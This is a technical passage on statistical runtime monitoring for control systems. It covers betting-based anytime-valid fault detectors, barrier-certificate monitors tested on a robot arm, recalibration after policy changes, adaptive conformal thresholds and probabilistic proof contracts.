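A detector for the stable scalar plant can limit its false alarm probability if the healthy disturbance stays within 0.1 and averages zero, whatever happened before. At each step, the detector computes the sum of disturbance and fault as m = r(k+1) − 0.4 r(k). It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score by 1 + 5m at every step. In a healthy plant, this factor is never negative and averages 1, so the expected score stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is then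 at most α. An alarm triggered at a score of 20 therefore has a false alarm probability of at most 5 per cent over the entire run, regardless of how long the run lasts or when someone checks the score.

If a constant fault of 0.05 begins while the disturbance is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, the score typically grows by about 22 per cent per step and passes 20 after about 15 steps. The fixed threshold of 0.167 is certain to detect only constant faults above 0.2. The score's greater sensitivity comes entirely from the assumption that the disturbance averages zero. A steady wind would violate that assumption and set off the alarm on a healthy machine.

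Unlike a threshold, the test also becomes slower to detect a fault after a long healthy period. During healthy operation, the score tends to fall by about 4 per cent per step. If the fault begins after 1,000 healthy steps, the score must first recover, and the alarm takes around 250 steps. This delay depends on the choice of bets, which therefore matters as much as the test's validity.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to a set of models, so the bet has to be fair for every model in the set. In the paper's example, an agent moves along a line of cells. The model gives a step to the right a probability of success between 0.65 and 0.85, but wind has raised the true probability to 0.95. A bet that multiplies the score by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip is fair, because its average multiplier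 under the model is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. With this bet, an agent that always steps to the right in the wind triggers the alarm after about 67 steps. A bolder bet multiplies the score by 1/0.85 after a success and by zero after a slip. Its average multiplier in the wind is higher, but the first slip permanently reduces the score to zero.

How quickly a monitor finds good bets depends on the information it uses. For an agent that usually moves left, a monitor given the true wind would need about 130 steps. One that learns every transition separately needed about 2,100, because it has to learn the same wind again in each cell. One that uses only each outcome's probability under the model needed about 1,200. If the agent moves left and right equally often, this probability-only monitor detects nothing, since the errors for the two directions cancel. A monitor that also receives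 the agent's coordinates needed about 350 steps.

Kurečka and colleagues ran their general-purpose monitor on 925 combinations of environment and model, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps each. Whenever the model set contained the true system, the false alarm rate stayed below the permitted 5 per cent. Their monitor missed 5.0 per cent of the deviations detected by a reference monitor that knew the true probabilities, compared with 15.8 and 21.5 per cent for the two older kinds of monitor. They also prove that no valid monitor for sets of this type can beat every betting monitor, so using the betting format sacrifices no performance. The method requires a finite number of states, so applying it to the helicopter would first require dividing the state space into cells.

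### Testing a certificate on a robot arm

The other October paper, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* by Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), needs no model of the plant at run time. It starts from a probabilistic barrier certificate, a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If its average value never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start. When B comes from training data, this condition may be false. The monitor multiplies its score by

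1 + λ(B(t+1) − B(t))

at each step, and chooses λ from past values only. It stops betting when B has recently been falling, which limits the losses during healthy operation.

An alarm means that the certificate is no longer supported, which does not necessarily mean the system is in danger. In one simulated system with an added disturbance, 47 per cent of runs raised an alarm, but none left the safe set. In another, 43 per cent of runs left the safe set, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23 per cent.

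The most realistic test used a vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The policy opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and placed a wine bottle on a rack. Cao and colleagues injected six faults, for example by rotating the commanded direction by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. The table gives percentages of the 180 faulty runs.

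| | No intervention | Stop at the alarm | Corrected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised an alarm | 76.11 | 76.11 | 18.33 |
| Left the safe workspace | 46.11 | 10.56 | 0.56 |
| Completed the task | 6.67 | 5.56 | 56.11 |

No fault-free run raised an alarm, which is encouraging but weak evidence because there were only ten starting positions for each of the three tasks. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of fault-free runs would raise none in 30 such runs about one time in 24. Cao and colleagues set α to 10 per cent, but they lowered the alarm level early in each run to react faster, which raises the proven limit on false alarms to about 27 per cent. With the standard alarm level, 22 per cent of the faulty runs left the workspace despite the stop.

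Some failures happened before enough evidence had built up. Under the strongest push and some of the rotated commands, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps. Cao and colleagues mention a detector by Rao and colleagues as an alternative for such policies. It adds up deviations in a similar way but sets its alarm level from recorded successful runs, so it depends on those runs remaining representative.

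### When the policy changes

Correcting the policy helped the robot arm most, but a new policy visits new states, so recordings made under the old policy may no longer be representative.

For the scalar plant with an exact model, old recordings remain valid after retraining because the residual doesn't depend on the policy, as long as the disturbance doesn't depend on the state. They are no longer valid if the model uses the wrong coefficient from the previous section. If the old policy kept the state within 1, calibration gives a threshold of at most 0.25. A new policy that holds the state at 10 produces a residual of about 0.83 on a healthy machine, so every run ends in a false alarm.

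The consequences are worse when an action check uses the calibrated number. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a case in which the state x must stay positive. The model assumes that x changes at the rate u, while the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. The calibration policy always outputs −0.3. The true state rises, every recorded run is safe, and 90 per cent of the runs have a model error of at most 1.34. The designer then adds a check meant to keep x positive, with a margin of 1.34 for model error. The check replaces −0.3 with a strong positive command, which raises x in the model but actually pushes it below zero, so every run becomes unsafe. The larger commands also increase the model error, so no run stays within the calibrated 1.34.

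The problem is circular. The margin determines the policy, the policy determines which errors occur, and the errors determine the margin.

### Repairing the guarantee, and what each repair costs

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve this circularity by changing the policy in small steps. They assume that when the margin moves from r to r′, the largest model error in any run changes by at most κ|r′ − r|. After each round of recordings, they pick the smallest new margin that covers the calibrated error q plus this possible change. Suppose the old margin is 1.0 and κ is 0.3. If the new recordings give a q of 0.8, the next margin is 0.846, because 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.154 = 0.846. If q is 1.2, the margin rises to 1.286.

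They tested this on a simulated vehicle in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with 200 new recorded runs per round. The target was for the margin to cover the model error in at least 90 per cent of runs. A margin calibrated once covered it in 66.8 per cent, one recalibrated every round without the extra allowance in 87.2 per cent, and their version, which included the allowance, in 99.8 per cent. Part of the excess over the target comes from the strict form of calibration, which uses the 198th smallest error from 200 runs. None of the three versions hit an obstacle, so the experiment shows a difference in coverage but not in safety.

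This method requires a value for κ, which depends on the slopes of the unknown plant and can grow exponentially with the length of the run. It also needs new recordings after every change, and the overall confidence falls with each round. In the maze, each round had a 5 per cent chance of an unrepresentative calibration set. Over 20 rounds these chances add up to 100 per cent, so the sum gives no assurance that all the rounds were valid.

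Adaptive conformal calibration makes no assumption about where the data come from. It adjusts the level δ that sets the threshold after every step:

δ(k+1) = δ(k) + γ(α − e(k))

Here e(k) is 1 if the prediction error exceeded the threshold (a miss) and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers δ, which raises the threshold. Since δ stays within fixed limits, the long-run share of misses must approach α, however the environment behaves.

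The guarantee applies only to the average over time. With α at 5 per cent, γ at 0.005 and δ starting at 0.05, a sudden change can cause 11 misses in a row before the threshold reaches its maximum, whereas the unstable plant with a crashed computer was beyond recovery after four steps. The method also suits a fault detector badly, because a threshold that is always adjusted to restore an alarm rate of 5 per cent will rise after a lasting fault until alarms become rare again, much as the adaptive observer learned the fault.

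It fits an action check better, where the threshold is a safety margin. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) object that the standard rule reacts in the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace e(k) with e(k)(1 + βc), where c measures how badly the system violated its limits, so a severe violation raises the margin more than a mild one. The long-run share of violations is then at most α, and their average cost is at most α/β.

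In simulations of a car that has to climb out of a valley, with α at 10 per cent, the share of steps in violation fell from 5.98 to 1.53 per cent and the average cost fell by almost four fifths. The task score was about 7 per cent worse. The theorem assumes that some command always satisfies the current margin, which Wu and colleagues justify by pointing to fallbacks such as emergency braking. In a plant like the unstable one, the maximum margin may rule out every command.

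A distributionally robust threshold allows in advance for a limited change in conditions. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most 2 percentage points between the old and new conditions. Setting the threshold at the 97th smallest of 99 peaks then gives at most 3 + 2 = 5 per cent false alarms. If the difference can reach 5 points, no finite threshold from 99 runs guarantees a 5 per cent limit. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues criticize existing methods of this type because the designer has to know the size of the change beforehand. In their example with the reversed model, the errors under the old and new policies don't overlap, so only an allowance of 100 points would cover the change.

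### A proof with a probability attached

These methods can supply the numbers that a contract takes for granted. Suppose an engineer computes the largest disturbance in each of 99 healthy runs of the scalar plant, using the error equation, and the 95th smallest is 0.08. The contract becomes:

```
/*@ requires y == x && \abs(w) <= 0.08;
    requires \abs(x - xhat) <= 0.134;
    ensures  \abs(x - xhat) <= 0.134; */
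{
  xhat = 0.9*xhat + u + 0.5*(y - xhat);
  //@ ghost x = 0.9*x + u + w;
}
```

The verifier has to show that 0.4 × 0.134 + 0.08 is at most 0.134, which is true in exact arithmetic. The proof covers every sequence of disturbances within 0.08, and the recordings show that the disturbances in the next healthy run stay within 0.08 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. So if the error starts within 0.134, a detector with a threshold of 0.134 has at least a 95 per cent probability of raising no false alarm during that run.

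Calibrating the peak residual directly could give a lower threshold, because it doesn't have to allow for the worst order of disturbances. Going through the contract is useful for more than the threshold, because the action check and the rounding margin also use the bounds on w and on the error.

All these methods have the same form. The verifier proves that the property holds if the plant lies in a certain set of models, and the data show with probability 1 − δ that it does. The property is therefore guaranteed only with probability 1 − δ, however carefully the proof was checked. When a certificate rests on several sets of data, their error probabilities add up. If the bound on the disturbance has a 5 per cent chance of failing and a separate bound on the sensor error has a 1 per cent chance, the certificate holds with a probability of at least 94 per cent. In the Pacman example, the shield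 permits a 5 per cent risk per episode and the model set has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the overall risk for the next episode can be as high as 10 per cent.

The verifier never checks the condition itself. It treats 0.08 as an ordinary constant, so if somebody types 0.008 and adjusts the threshold to match, the proof still succeeds. Another contract, on the program that picks the threshold, can close part of the gap. Its postcondition can require that at least 95 of the 99 stored values are at or below the result and at most 94 are strictly below it. Without the second requirement, a result of one million would also pass. But no contract can establish that the 99 runs were healthy, or that the next one resembles them.

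A sequential test can check the condition during operation, and an alarm is a reason to withdraw the certificate. The certificate also needs review when the policy is retrained, even without an alarm. The proof still holds because the code hasn't changed, but the 95 per cent figure applied to runs under the old policy. The engineer should therefore record next to the constant the policy and recordings it came from, and treat it as expired when either changes.
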